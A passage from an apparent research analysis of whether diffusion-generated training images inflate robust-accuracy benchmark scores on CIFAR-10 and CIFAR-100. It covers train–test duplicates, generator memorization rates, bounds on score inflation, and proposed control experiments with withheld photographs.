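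For CIFAR-10, the 2,000 new test images that Recht and colleagues collected are a convenient unseen set. Suppose two of them, or 0.1%, have a generated image within some distance. About ten of the 10,000 official test images should then have one by chance. Two is a small number to extrapolate from, so anything from one to 36 would be unsurprising, but 100 would be strong evidence of a problem. The new images come from a slightly different distribution, so they may lie farther from the generated images, which would make the official test images look leaked even without leakage. A team that trains its own generator can avoid this by setting aside 2,000 training images before training and using them as the unseen set. An outside auditor can run the same comparison on a generator whose training data is well documented.

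The closest pairs need to be checked by eye, whatever threshold is used. The auditor might take the 200 test images with the smallest calibrated distances, place each beside its generated match, and mix these pairs at random with pairs from the unseen set. Someone who does not know which set each pair came from can then judge whether the two images show the same photograph. Shared accidental details, such as an identical branch behind a bird, are better evidence of this than a shared pose or colour.

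An auditor can test the search by planting known copies among the generated images. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mixed real faces into a synthetic dataset and confirmed that Scaled Overlap rose in proportion to the share they added. For CIFAR-10, an auditor could crop, shift and recolour 100 test images, add them to the generated set, and count how many the search recovers. Finding no other copies is good evidence that copies of that kind are rare or absent if the search recovers 95 of the 100, but weak evidence if it recovers only 40.

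### When distance is not enough

Generated data can also reveal information about individual real records without closely resembling them, so distances can look normal even when a generator has retained that information. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) tested distance-based privacy measures on several kinds of generator, including diffusion models, and found that the measures consistently missed leakage. Some generated records contained a value that identified one real person but were far from that person's record because the other values differed. Similarly, Zamanlooy and colleagues found that with a diffusion model called TabDiff, the share of generated records closer to the training data than to held-out data stayed near its ideal value while membership inference attacks became much more successful. Both results concern privacy in tabular data, and information that identifies a record would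 not necessarily help a classifier.

An auditor who has the generator's weights can look for such traces directly. A diffusion model usually removes noise more accurately from images it trained on. Nasr and colleagues used this in a membership inference attack on CIFAR-10, comparing each image's denoising loss with its losses under models that had and had not trained on it. The attack identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If it worked equally well on the test split, it would flag about 7,100 of the 10,000 test images if the generator had trained on all 60,000 images, and about 100 if the generator had trained only on the training split.

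## Copies of training images that also appear in the test set

A generator trained only on the training split can still reproduce a test image if the split contains a near-duplicate of that image and the generator memorizes the near-duplicate. The copy usually gets the correct label too, because a class-conditional generator learns each training photograph together with its class, and a labelling classifier trained on the photograph will almost certainly give a copy the same class. If the benchmark gives the training photograph and the test image the same label, the robust classifier effectively trains on a test image with its correct label. The size of the problem depends on how many test images have a near-duplicate in the training split and how often generators copy training images.

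### Duplicates across the CIFAR splits

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched both CIFAR datasets for such pairs. They trained a small convolutional network on the training split and used its features to find the closest training image to each test image. One person then inspected the pairs in order of increasing distance and sorted them into four categories:

- exact duplicates, in which almost all pixels are the same
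- near-duplicates, which come from the same camera shot but differ in processing, such as a shift or a change of colour
- very similar images, whose differences are visible only at a second glance
- different images

The search ended after 20 different pairs in a row.

Barz and Denzler found that 286 CIFAR-10 test images (2.86%) and 891 CIFAR-100 test images (8.91%) had a duplicate of one of the first three kinds in the training split. The paper's better-known figures of 3.3% and 10% also count 39 and 104 duplicates within the test splits, although its abstract describes them all as duplicates of training images. Duplicates within the test split don't matter here, because a generator can't memorize a photograph that isn't in its training data. Most of the pairs were near-duplicates, and CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates. Barz and Denzler suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its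 classes are narrower, and 500 different pictures of maples are harder to find than 5,000 of birds.

Both datasets inherited the problem from Tiny Images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes removing about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100 test images from that collection. These totals presumably include the 10,000 originals in each test set, but that still leaves many extra copies.

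It is uncertain how many CIFAR-10 test images have duplicates in the training set. Barz and Denzler note that Recht and colleagues had put the share at 8%, more than twice what Barz and Denzler found. Recht and colleagues might have defined duplicates more loosely.

Ordinary classifiers make very few errors on these images. ResNet-110 made no errors on the CIFAR-10 duplicates, compared with 5.3% on the full test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the duplicates and 26.1% overall. The paired images must therefore nearly always have the same label.

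To remove the advantage, Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new photographs from Tiny Images and released the results as ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. They trained six architectures and tested each on the old and new test sets. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two nearly tied models swapped places.

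Memorization probably accounts for only part of that rise. ciFAIR-10 replaces at most 325 of CIFAR-10's test images, and ResNet-110 made 51 more errors on it than on CIFAR-10. Its error rate on the replacements was therefore at least 16%, compared with about 5.4% on test images without training duplicates. If the replacements had been as easy as those images, its overall error rate would have risen by only about 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.51. Barz and Denzler rejected any candidate replacement that closely resembled an existing image, which may have left them with unusually hard photographs.

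Overlap between splits is also common in image datasets other than CIFAR. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) found it in all five datasets whose splits it compared. The paper compared images by their CLIP features and counted two images as identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was 0.95 to 0.98. By this measure, 1.58% of ImageNet's validation images had an identical training image and another 1.78% had a nearly identical one.

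These duplicates don't always raise a score. Of the 1,680 affected ImageNet images, 868 had a different label from their training copy. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 80.37% of the whole validation set, 96.06% of the duplicates with matching labels, and 30.99% of those with conflicting labels. Some of the conflicting images may be hard to label anyway, since one photograph can show several kinds of object. In CIFAR, the labels almost always match, so duplicates should mostly raise scores.

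### How often generators copy

In theory, a diffusion model trained to perfection would produce only copies. Given a noisy image *y* at noise level σ, the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss returns a weighted average of the training images *x*ᵢ:

*D*(*y*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*y* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

At high noise levels, the average gives weight to many training images, so it is blurry. As sampling continues and σ shrinks, almost all the weight shifts to the nearest training image, so the finished sample is a copy of it.

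Real networks mostly avoid copying training images. According to *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026), the networks learn a smoother version of the weights on the training images, so several neighbouring images continue to influence the result. The smoothing works less well for photographs that have no close neighbours or that occur many times in the training set, so generators tend to copy them.

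In the extraction experiment described earlier, Nasr and colleagues used models trained on half of CIFAR-10's training split. They also tested public models trained on the whole split, as in robustness work, and generated about a million images from each. The original DDPM copied 232 different training images, and an improved version copied 301. Five generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real, each copied between 49 and 150.

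Few of those copies are likely to match a test image. The 286 affected CIFAR-10 test images correspond to at most 286 training images, or 0.57% of the training split. If the DDPM copied training images at random, its 232 copied images would include one or two of these. But copying isn't random. A diffusion model and a StyleGAN copied 244 of the same images, when chance would predict about ten. Photographs that appear widely on the web may be more likely both to be copied and to have a near-duplicate in the test set. Even if this made a match 20 times as likely, the million samples would contain copies matching only about 27 test images, or 0.27% of the test set, though a larger pool could contain more.

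Copying seems more common on CIFAR-10 than on larger datasets. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) examined 100,000 images from each of 41 generators and found that most of the CIFAR-10 models produced exact copies of training images. It found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet or large collections of faces and bedrooms.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained EDM, the generator that Wang and colleagues used, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found no copies among 10,000 samples. That sample is small, since at the DDPM's rate it would be expected to contain only about two copies. Finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, or 15,000 copies in a pool of 50 million.

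The criterion also misses copies of photographs that occur twice in the training split. Gu and colleagues count a sample as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest, but a copy of a duplicated photograph lies close to both versions. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *SolidMark* that memorization measures have biases that depend on the dataset. The rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

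### When generators start to copy

Training-set size has the clearest effect on copying. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10 subsets and drew 500 samples from each model. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

| Training images | Training steps | Copies among 500 samples |
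|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 483 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 401 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

The zeros for the two largest sets are weak evidence, because Majhi and Bagchi compared the samples with only 2,000 of the training images. They also found that the data-copying test by Meehan and colleagues flagged ten of 24 generators that copied essentially nothing, so a strongly negative *Z* doesn't prove copying.

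*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) found that 92.2% of samples from an EDM trained on 1,000 images were copies, compared with none from an EDM trained on all 50,000. The difference came from the middle of the denoising process. Copying fell to zero when the 50,000-image model was used for the intermediate noise levels and the 1,000-image model for the rest, and the opposite swap raised it to 92.2%. Larger models also copy from larger training sets. Gu and colleagues found that a network with 2.5 times as many channels could reach a 90% copying rate with about 5,000 training images instead of 1,000.

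Copying also depends on how long a model trains. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The models began to produce good images after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, so larger training sets left a longer period in which models produced good images without copying. The delay also grew with the dataset when every update used the whole training set, so it cannot be explained only by models seeing each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the fine detail that distinguishes individual training images, which networks learn slowly, and more slowly as the dataset grows.

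A rough extrapolation suggests that normal CIFAR-10 training ends well before copying becomes widespread. At 300 steps per image, a model trained on 50,000 images would start copying after 15 million steps. Copying starts proportionally sooner in wider networks, so a network four times as wide would start after nearly four million. A standard EDM run of 4,000 epochs, with 512 images per batch, takes about 390,000 steps. This estimate could be far off because the datasets and optimizers differ, but Gu and colleagues' unconditional EDM produced no detectable copies even after 12,000 epochs. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) reports that a different kind of generator sometimes produced near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 training photographs after about 10,000 epochs, including a mirror image of a bird.

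Images repeated in the training data are a greater danger. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a diffusion model on the full CIFAR-10 training split but repeated 64 of its images between two and 800 times. About a third of the generated samples, 16,605 of 50,000, were copies of those 64 images.

They also tested how often a picture must appear in the training set before a model copies it. They added pictures from several sources, including the CIFAR-10 test set, to 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with each added picture appearing between one and 32 times, and drew 100,000 samples from the trained model. A model that only reproduced its training data would have output each unrepeated picture about nine times, but the added pictures appeared in the samples only if they occurred about eight times or more in the training set. The experiment used only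 six pictures per source at each level of repetition, and robustness pools are hundreds of times larger than its 100,000 samples. Still, the result suggests that a model trained on a test image once or twice would rarely reproduce it.

A model can retain a picture that it rarely generates. López Amado and colleagues applied the denoiser repeatedly to each added picture and measured the highest noise level at which the picture survived. This flagged 25.6% of the added CIFAR-10 test images that never appeared among the samples, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Only generated images reach the robust classifier, so pictures that the model retains but rarely generates are a much smaller concern for test scores than those it copies.

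Removing repeated images from the training data reduces copying but does not eliminate it. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 similar images from CIFAR-10's training split and retrained their model, the number of training images it copied fell from 1,280 to 986. Isolated photographs, which have few similar images near them in the training data, are one likely reason that so many remained. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) links copying to this sparsity and finds that the link weakens as the training set grows.

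Class labels make copying more likely, which matters because Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional EDM. Gu and colleagues found more copying with the ten CIFAR-10 labels than without labels, and about as much with ten randomly assigned labels as with the real ones. When they gave each of the 50,000 training images its own label, more than 65% of samples were copies. A CIFAR-10 label is shared by 5,000 images, so it does far less to single out one of them. A class-conditional EDM therefore probably copies only slightly more than the unconditional EDM, whose rate was zero.

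### How much duplicates could inflate a score

The share of test images with duplicates limits the damage even if the generator copies every one of their training counterparts. Let *d* be that share and *s* the reported robust accuracy. In the worst case, the classifier gets all the duplicates right, so its accuracy on the remaining images is (*s* − *d*)/(1 − *d*). If the duplicates would otherwise have been as hard as the rest, the inflation is at most

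*s* − (*s* − *d*)/(1 − *d*) = *d*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *d*)

The table applies this to the 70-layer networks of Wang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Robust accuracy | Test images with training duplicates | Largest inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.69% | 2.86% (Barz and Denzler) | 0.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.69% | 8% (Recht and colleagues) | 2.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 8.91% (Barz and Denzler) | 5.6 points |

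The better-known duplicate shares of 3.3% and 10% would inflate the score by about 1.0 and 6.4 points, respectively. The inflation could be larger if the duplicates were unusually hard, but it could not exceed the duplicate share *d*.

Generated data has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six to nine points, and duplicates can't explain most of that gain. The 28-layer network rose from 54.57% to 63.69% with 20 million generated images. For duplicates to account for that whole increase, about 20% of the test images would need a counterpart in the training split, but even the higher estimate is only 8%.

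The CIFAR-100 bound is much less reassuring. Wang and colleagues beat the previous best score achieved without outside data by 8.03 points, and the bound of 5.6 points is most of that margin. Duplicates could explain the whole margin if they affected 12.3% of the test images, which is not far above the 8.91% that Barz and Denzler found.

Both bounds probably overstate the bias in a comparison, because a model trained without generated data sees the same duplicates. It trains directly on the original photographs, with their true labels. Let *a*₁ and *a*₀ be the robust accuracies on the duplicates with and without generated data, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ the accuracies on the other test images. The duplicates then change the measured gain by

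*d* × [(*a*₁ − *a*₀) − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)]

Duplicates inflate the measured gain from generated data only if that data helps more on the duplicates than on other test images. If the models trained with and without generated data both classify every duplicate correctly, the duplicates make the gain look smaller than it is, by about 0.3 points for a nine-point gain on CIFAR-10.

Generated data also reduces the number of times a classifier trains on each original. Over 400 epochs, the 28-layer network trained on each real photograph 400 times without generated images and about 80 times with them, because real photographs then made up only a fifth of each batch. Copies in the generated pool would offset little of this reduction. If the generator copied a particular photograph once per million samples, the pool of 20 million would contain 20 copies, and the classifier would train on about 16 of them.

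Showing a classifier a photograph less often doesn't always make it memorize the photograph less. In *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) mixed real photographs with images from text-to-image models, using four generated images for each real one. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a membership inference attack identified 21.2% of the real training images, up from 12% without generated data, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They attribute the increase to systematic differences between generated images and photographs, which make the real images unusual within the mixture, so the classifier has to memorize them individually.

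The effect should be weaker for a generator such as EDM, whose images closely resemble the CIFAR photographs. If it occurs with EDM too, generated data could help a classifier more on the duplicates than on other test images. On CIFAR-100, this might account for a few points of the gain. Researchers could check by scoring the 891 duplicates separately.

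## Does similarity to the test set inflate scores?

Even when a generator has copied nothing, some of its images will closely resemble test images by chance. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these matches may inflate the leading models' robustness scores. The paper's findings fit that explanation, but they would also appear if the generated images contained no information about the particular test images. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need photographs that no part of the pipeline has used.

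### The case for an information advantage

Pan and colleagues compare generated and real images by their features rather than their pixels. They report that large generated sets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images. The test images that benefit most from generated data also have the closest matches. A classifier trained on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can be about as robust as one trained on all of them. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage", because classifiers in effect train on near-duplicates of test images.

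Pan and colleagues describe the similarity as an inherent result of generating so many images. It can therefore arise without anyone making a mistake, and an auditor who traced every component would find nothing wrong.

The advantage could be large, because adversarially trained classifiers can do much better on their own training images than on new ones. When Wang and colleagues trained a 28-layer network without generated images, its training loss approached zero, but its robust accuracy on the test set ended at 46.47% under a 40-step PGD attack. If a close match gave a test image even a fraction of a training image's advantage, scores could rise by several points.

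But that advantage shrinks as the pool of generated images grows. Wang and colleagues found that with more generated data, accuracy on the training images fell while test accuracy rose. A classifier that sees each generated image at most once has little chance to memorize it, and an image that only resembles a test image should help even less with that test image.

If the independence proof's premises hold, chance matches can't bias the score as an estimate for new images from the same distribution, because new images would have equally close matches. Pan and colleagues have a stronger case if "true generalization" means robustness on photographs from other sources. Robustness can differ widely between image sources, as Gowal and colleagues found when they trained a 28-layer network only on BigGAN images. It reached about 95% robust accuracy on 10,000 new BigGAN images but only 43.34% on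 the photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. The higher figure is a valid estimate for BigGAN images but is almost useless for predicting robustness on photographs. With a million DDPM images, the gap was only 5.74 points, and accuracy on the photographs was 58.43%.

### Larger pools contain closer matches

The distance from a test image to its nearest neighbour depends on how many images there are to choose from. Let *n* be the size of the pool and *d* its effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. The expected number of generated images within a small distance *r* of a test image is about *cnr*ᵈ, where *c* is larger for more common kinds of image. The nearest one typically lies where this number reaches one:

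*r* ≈ (1/*cn*)^(1/*d*)

A pool of 50 million generated images is a thousand times as large as CIFAR-10's training split. If the effective dimension is 25 and the generator imitates the training distribution well, the nearest match moves closer by a factor of

1,000^(−1/25) ≈ 0.76

The distance therefore shrinks by about a quarter, even if the generated images are no more realistic than the training photographs and have no connection to the test set. It would halve with 10 effective dimensions and shrink by 13% with 50. With 300 million images and 25 dimensions, it would shrink by 29%.

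A fair comparison therefore needs sets of equal size. A researcher could draw 50,000 generated images at random, then measure the distance from each test image to the nearest of these and to the nearest of the 50,000 training images. If the generated images were still closer, sample size could not be the reason. But in the nearest-neighbour check by Gowal and colleagues, which used equal sets, DDPM images had too many of their nearest neighbours among themselves. This suggests that they lie slightly farther from photographs than photographs lie from one another.

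"Near-duplicate" may also be too strong a term for most of these matches. Sehwag and colleagues measured the average pixel distance from a generated image to its nearest real image, and got 9.34 for the DDPM. If this is a Euclidean distance with pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical difference per value is

9.34 / √3,072 ≈ 0.17

This is more than five times the attack limit of 8/255, or 0.031. A pool a thousand times larger might reduce it by a quarter, which would still leave it at about four times the limit. These are averages, so some test images will have much closer matches, and two pictures with different pixels can have similar features. But a model that learns to resist small changes to one picture does not automatically resist them in another picture that far away.

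More images also improve robustness where leakage is impossible. Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on between 2,000 and 10 million StyleGAN images, then tested it on 100,000 other StyleGAN images. Robust accuracy kept rising with the number of training images, both on these and on the CIFAR-10 test set. The held-out StyleGAN images were new samples from the same generator, so larger training sets contained closer matches to them but no information about which images they were. The attack was weak (four-step PGD), so the accuracy figures may be too high, but this argument depends only on the trend.

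### Typical images are easier and have closer matches

A test image's similarity to the generated pool also depends on how common that kind of image is. By the formula above, assuming 25 dimensions, a test image from a region 100 times as dense as another has a nearest match about 17% closer. A brown horse standing side-on in a field will have closer matches than a horse photographed from above, and will probably be easier to classify because the original training split contains more pictures like it. Similarity and robustness would therefore be correlated across test images even if the generator had no information about the test set.

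This explains why well-matched images have high accuracy, but not why they gain the most from generated data. The easiest images can't gain anything, since a classifier trained without generated data already gets them right. The larger gains also have an ordinary explanation. A generator produces most of its images in the regions where real images are common, so the classifier gets the most extra training data there. Images in those regions that it would otherwise narrowly misclassify are the most likely to improve.

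Gowal and colleagues' theory of why generated data helps makes a similar prediction. One condition is coverage, meaning the generator must have some chance of producing images in every region where realistic images occur. Robustness should then improve most where coverage is best, so a correlation between similarity and gains is evidence that generated data works as intended.

To test whether test images benefit from more than similarity, a researcher would need photographs that the generator has never seen. For each of these photographs and each test image, the researcher would record the distance to the nearest generated image and whether generated data changed the classifier's answer. If test images and unseen photographs with equally close matches gain equally, the correlation comes from coverage. If the test images gain more, something besides similarity is helping them. The researcher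 should score CIFAR-10 test images with duplicates in the training split separately, since the classifier also trained directly on those duplicates.

### Training on the closest 1%

The most striking finding is that 1% of the images can replace the full set, but those images were chosen for their closeness to the test images, so they depend on the test set even if the full pool doesn't. Choosing 10,000 images from a million can convey about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, while the bound given earlier permits a five-point bias from about nine bytes. The selection can therefore add information about the test set that the full pool didn't contain, and a classifier trained on the 1% may match one trained on the full set for a different reason.

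If the pool holds one million images, one percent of it is 10,000, or one for each test image. A researcher could therefore assemble an approximate copy of the test set from images that had no connection to it.

A classifier's performance with 1% of the images chosen without reference to the test set also matters. Wang and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They trained the same 28-layer network for 400 epochs with pools of different sizes, and it reached 54.37% without generated images.

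| Full pool | Robust accuracy | 1% of that number | Robust accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 64.05% | 50,000 | 55.71% | 14% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 100,000 | 58.85% | 46% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 200,000 | 59.91% | 56% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 500,000 | 62.76% | 83% |

With a pool of 50 million images, an ordinary 1% sample scores within two points of the full set, so it would not be surprising if the 1% closest to the test set did too. With a pool of five million, that result would be surprising, because an ordinary 1% sample keeps only a seventh of the gain. The smaller pools may come from the filtered million described earlier. If so, they are not strictly random samples, but the filter did not use test images.

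Stopping training early can also make a small set look better than it is, because a classifier trained with the full set is still improving. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025), a classifier trained with the full million DDPM images reached 55.9% robust accuracy after 100 epochs and 58.4% after up to 400, while those trained with smaller sets peaked at around 100 epochs.

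Ghosh and colleagues also show that a well-chosen subset of generated images can beat a random one, even if no test images are used to select it. They train an ordinary classifier on the training split, use it to extract features from each generated image, and group these features into clusters. They favour images that are almost as close to the second-nearest cluster centre as to the nearest, since these probably lie near the boundary between two classes. They mix in other images to avoid overfitting to these. The table gives AutoAttack results for a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10.

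| Share of one million DDPM images | Random choice | Choice favouring class boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 1% | 49.6% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 55.8% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| all | 58.4% | 58.4% |

The chosen 1% provides about a third of the benefit, while a random 1% provides almost none. Ghosh and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 25 epochs and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy, apparently on the test set. Selecting checkpoints this way may add a few tenths of a point to every score, but it can't explain differences of about three points between methods that followed the same procedure.

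On CIFAR-10, choosing images near class boundaries still takes far more than 1% of the million images to approach the full set's performance. If 10,000 images chosen by similarity to the test set matched the full million, they would score about six points higher than 10,000 chosen near class boundaries. That would be good evidence that similarity to test images is a very effective way to select training data, but not that a classifier trained on the full million had benefited from that similarity in the same way.

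Researchers can also choose generated images by how realistic they are, without consulting the test set. Sehwag and colleagues trained discriminators to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker could alter each image very slightly. They ranked six million DDPM images by discriminator score, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. The group scored as most realistic gave the highest robust accuracy, and the groups differed by up to four points.

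Their description implies that the discriminators were trained on CIFAR-10's training images and that the test images were used only to measure the discriminators' accuracy. Some information about the test images could still have leaked if they used those measurements to choose a discriminator, but far less than if they had ranked generated images by distance to each test image. The four-point spread therefore probably reflects how realistic the generated images were in general. Realistic images also tend to resemble test photographs, so a ranking by similarity to the test set would also reflect realism.

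Selecting images by realism helped little in practice. Sehwag and colleagues kept the most realistic 10 million of 15 million images and compared them with 10 million random ones. Robust accuracy rose from 55.6% to 55.7% for a ResNet-18 and from 60.3% to 60.6% for a larger network. These small gains don't contradict the larger spread between groups, because keeping two-thirds of a pool changes it much less than keeping a tenth.

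In a third example, Gowal and colleagues found that a small share of realistic images matters a great deal. They treated BigGAN's output as the real distribution and trained classifiers on a mixture of 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN images. As they increased the number of classes in that 1% from none to ten, robust accuracy on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images rose, especially for large networks. The only special link between the 1% and the test images was that they came from the same generator.

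A simple control would separate the effect of realism from the effect of knowing the test set. A researcher could choose the 1% of generated images closest to a set of unseen photographs, train a classifier on them, and score it on the official test set. If it matched a classifier trained on the 1% closest to the test images, the benefit would come from realism or coverage. If it did much worse, the benefit would depend on using those particular test images to choose the training data.

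### Gains that don't depend on close matches

Some of the improvement from generated data occurs without close matches to test images. The Gaussian blurs described earlier raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, although only 22 of 10,000 had a test image as their nearest neighbour. Gowal and colleagues found an improvement at every mixture they tried between 50% and 90% real images, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the gain from blurs is small, so most of the improvement from DDPM images could still have other explanations.

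Comparisons between generators show that the average closeness of generated images to real ones is a poor guide to their usefulness for training. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, with no real images, and measured its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. E2GAN's images had the smallest average pixel distance to their nearest real image, 8.96, but the classifier trained on them reached only 39.6%. The DDPM's images were farther away, at 9.34, and their classifier reached 53.1%, higher than the 48.7% from training on the 50,000 real images. Plain images tend to have smaller pixel distances, so this is weaker evidence against a link between feature similarity and robust accuracy.

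A measure of how well the whole distribution matches did much better. Sehwag and colleagues trained a series of discriminators, allowing the attacker larger changes each time. If the generated and real distributions are close, even small changes make the two kinds of image impossible to tell apart. Their measure, ARC, adds up the discriminator's accuracy above chance over all attack sizes ε:

ARC = ∫ (robust discrimination accuracy − ½) dε

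A lower ARC means a closer match between generated and real images. The DDPM scored 0.06, StyleGAN 0.32 and the least useful generator 1.55. Ranking all seven generators by ARC gave the same order as ranking them by the robust accuracy of classifiers trained on their images. Ranking them by FID or average pixel distance did not. Seven generators are a small sample, but the result suggests that overall realism and variety matter more than how close the average generated image is to an individual photograph.

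Better image quality also improves robust accuracy when the generator stays the same. When Wang and colleagues used five denoising steps instead of 20, the FID of their class-conditional EDM's images rose from 1.82 to 35.54, and robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 57.78%. The scaling law by Bartoldson and colleagues relates robust accuracy to the generator's FID as well as to network size and the amount of data.

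These trends can't show whether scores are inflated, because real robustness gains and close matches to test images could both produce them. A better generator imitates the real distribution more closely, which should improve true robustness, but it also produces closer matches to test images. More data has the same two effects. Researchers could test for inflation by fitting the scaling law twice to the same classifiers, once with their accuracy on the test set and once with their accuracy on unseen photographs. If close matches inflate the test scores, the two curves should diverge as the pool of generated images grows.

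### Withholding photographs from the generator

The most direct experiment is to set aside 10,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, 1,000 from each class, as a second test set, and to train the generator, the labelling classifier and the robust classifier without them. The withheld images should then have the same relationship to the generated pool as the test images do.

The researcher would compare two things. One is the distance from each image to its nearest generated image, which should have a similar distribution for both sets. The other is robust accuracy. If the generated data gives the test images a special advantage, the classifier should do better on them than on the withheld images. At 70% robust accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 10,000 is

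√2 × 0.46 ≈ 0.65 points

so the experiment could reliably detect an advantage of about two points but not one of half a point. Repeating it with other withheld images would reduce part of the error, but the test set's own sampling error of 0.46 points would remain.

The baseline should be a classifier trained on the same 40,000 real images without generated data. If the test set is easier than the withheld images, the baseline will score higher on it. The quantity of interest is then the gain from generated data on the test images minus the gain on the withheld ones.

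This comparison would not reveal inflation from duplicates shared between the training and test sets if the withheld images have about as many duplicates among the remaining training images as the test images do. Repeating the calculation without any test or withheld image that has a duplicate would show how much the duplicates contribute.

### Removing the closest generated images

If classifiers depend on close matches to the test set, removing those matches should lower their scores. A researcher could test this by deleting the 10,000 images closest to the test images from a pool of one million and retraining on the remaining 99%. The result would complement the finding about the closest 1%, since that small set might be sufficient for high robustness without being necessary.

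The usual control is to remove the same number of images at random. This should have almost no effect, since halving the pool from one million images to 500,000 lowered the score by only 0.59 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The randomly removed images should match those removed for their similarity to the test set, both in class and in how realistic they are. Otherwise, one removal might delete the best images and the other average ones.

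Even a well-matched random control is not enough, because deleting the images closest to the test set also uses the test set. It leaves a gap in the training data around every test image, which could lower the test score without any earlier leakage. The withheld photographs solve this problem. The researcher would train three kinds of classifier:

- one without the generated images closest to the test set
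- one without the generated images closest to the withheld photographs
- one without a matched random selection

Each model would be scored on both sets of photographs. If the pool holds no special information about the test set, removing the test set's closest matches should lower the test-set score about as much as removing the withheld photographs' closest matches lowers the score on those photographs. A larger drop on the test set would be evidence that the pool does hold such information.

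Five training runs of each kind would be enough to measure small changes. With the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.12 points given earlier, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.08 points on a fixed test set. Comparing losses on the two sets adds sampling error, probably a few tenths of a point. Ghosh and colleagues took 57 hours on one A100 GPU to train a 28-layer network with a million generated images, so 15 such runs would take about 36 days on one GPU, or under five days on eight.

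### Retesting existing models on new images

Published models can't be used in either experiment, because their generators were trained on the whole training split. They can, however, be tested on new photographs without further training. Croce and colleagues provide a software library that gives access to more than 80 robust models.

ciFAIR-10, the version of the test set in which Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates, isolates one possible source of inflation. It changes at most 325 images, so a score can't move by more than 3.25 points. The replacements seem to be harder than average, which means that a drop alone proves little. The useful comparison is whether models with generated data drop more than models without it. ciFAIR-100 is more informative because it changes up to 995 images, and duplicates could explain more of the reported gain on CIFAR-100.

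Recht and colleagues collected CIFAR-10.1, a test set of 2,000 new images, from Tiny Images. At that size, a robust accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about one percentage point. This is too imprecise for comparing neighbouring entries on the leaderboard, but generated data has a much larger effect. Suppose it raises robust accuracy by nine points on the original test set, and the models trained with and without it disagree on 15% of the images. The difference between the gains on the two test sets then has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If a third of the gain were specific to the original test images, the gain on CIFAR-10.1 would be three points smaller, a difference of more than three standard errors.

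Testing many models would give a clearer answer. A researcher could plot each model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 against its accuracy on the original test set, fit a line to the models trained without generated images, and check whether the models trained with them fall below it. Comparing only the drops in accuracy could mislead, because Recht and colleagues found that better classifiers lost less accuracy on the new images. The researcher would also have to extend the line beyond the models used to fit it, since the best models all use generated images.

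If models trained with generated data fall below the line, their scores could be inflated, or the generator could prepare them especially well for the original distribution. Testing them on the withheld photographs would distinguish these causes, because the photographs come from that distribution. If the models stay on the line, large inflation of either kind becomes unlikely.

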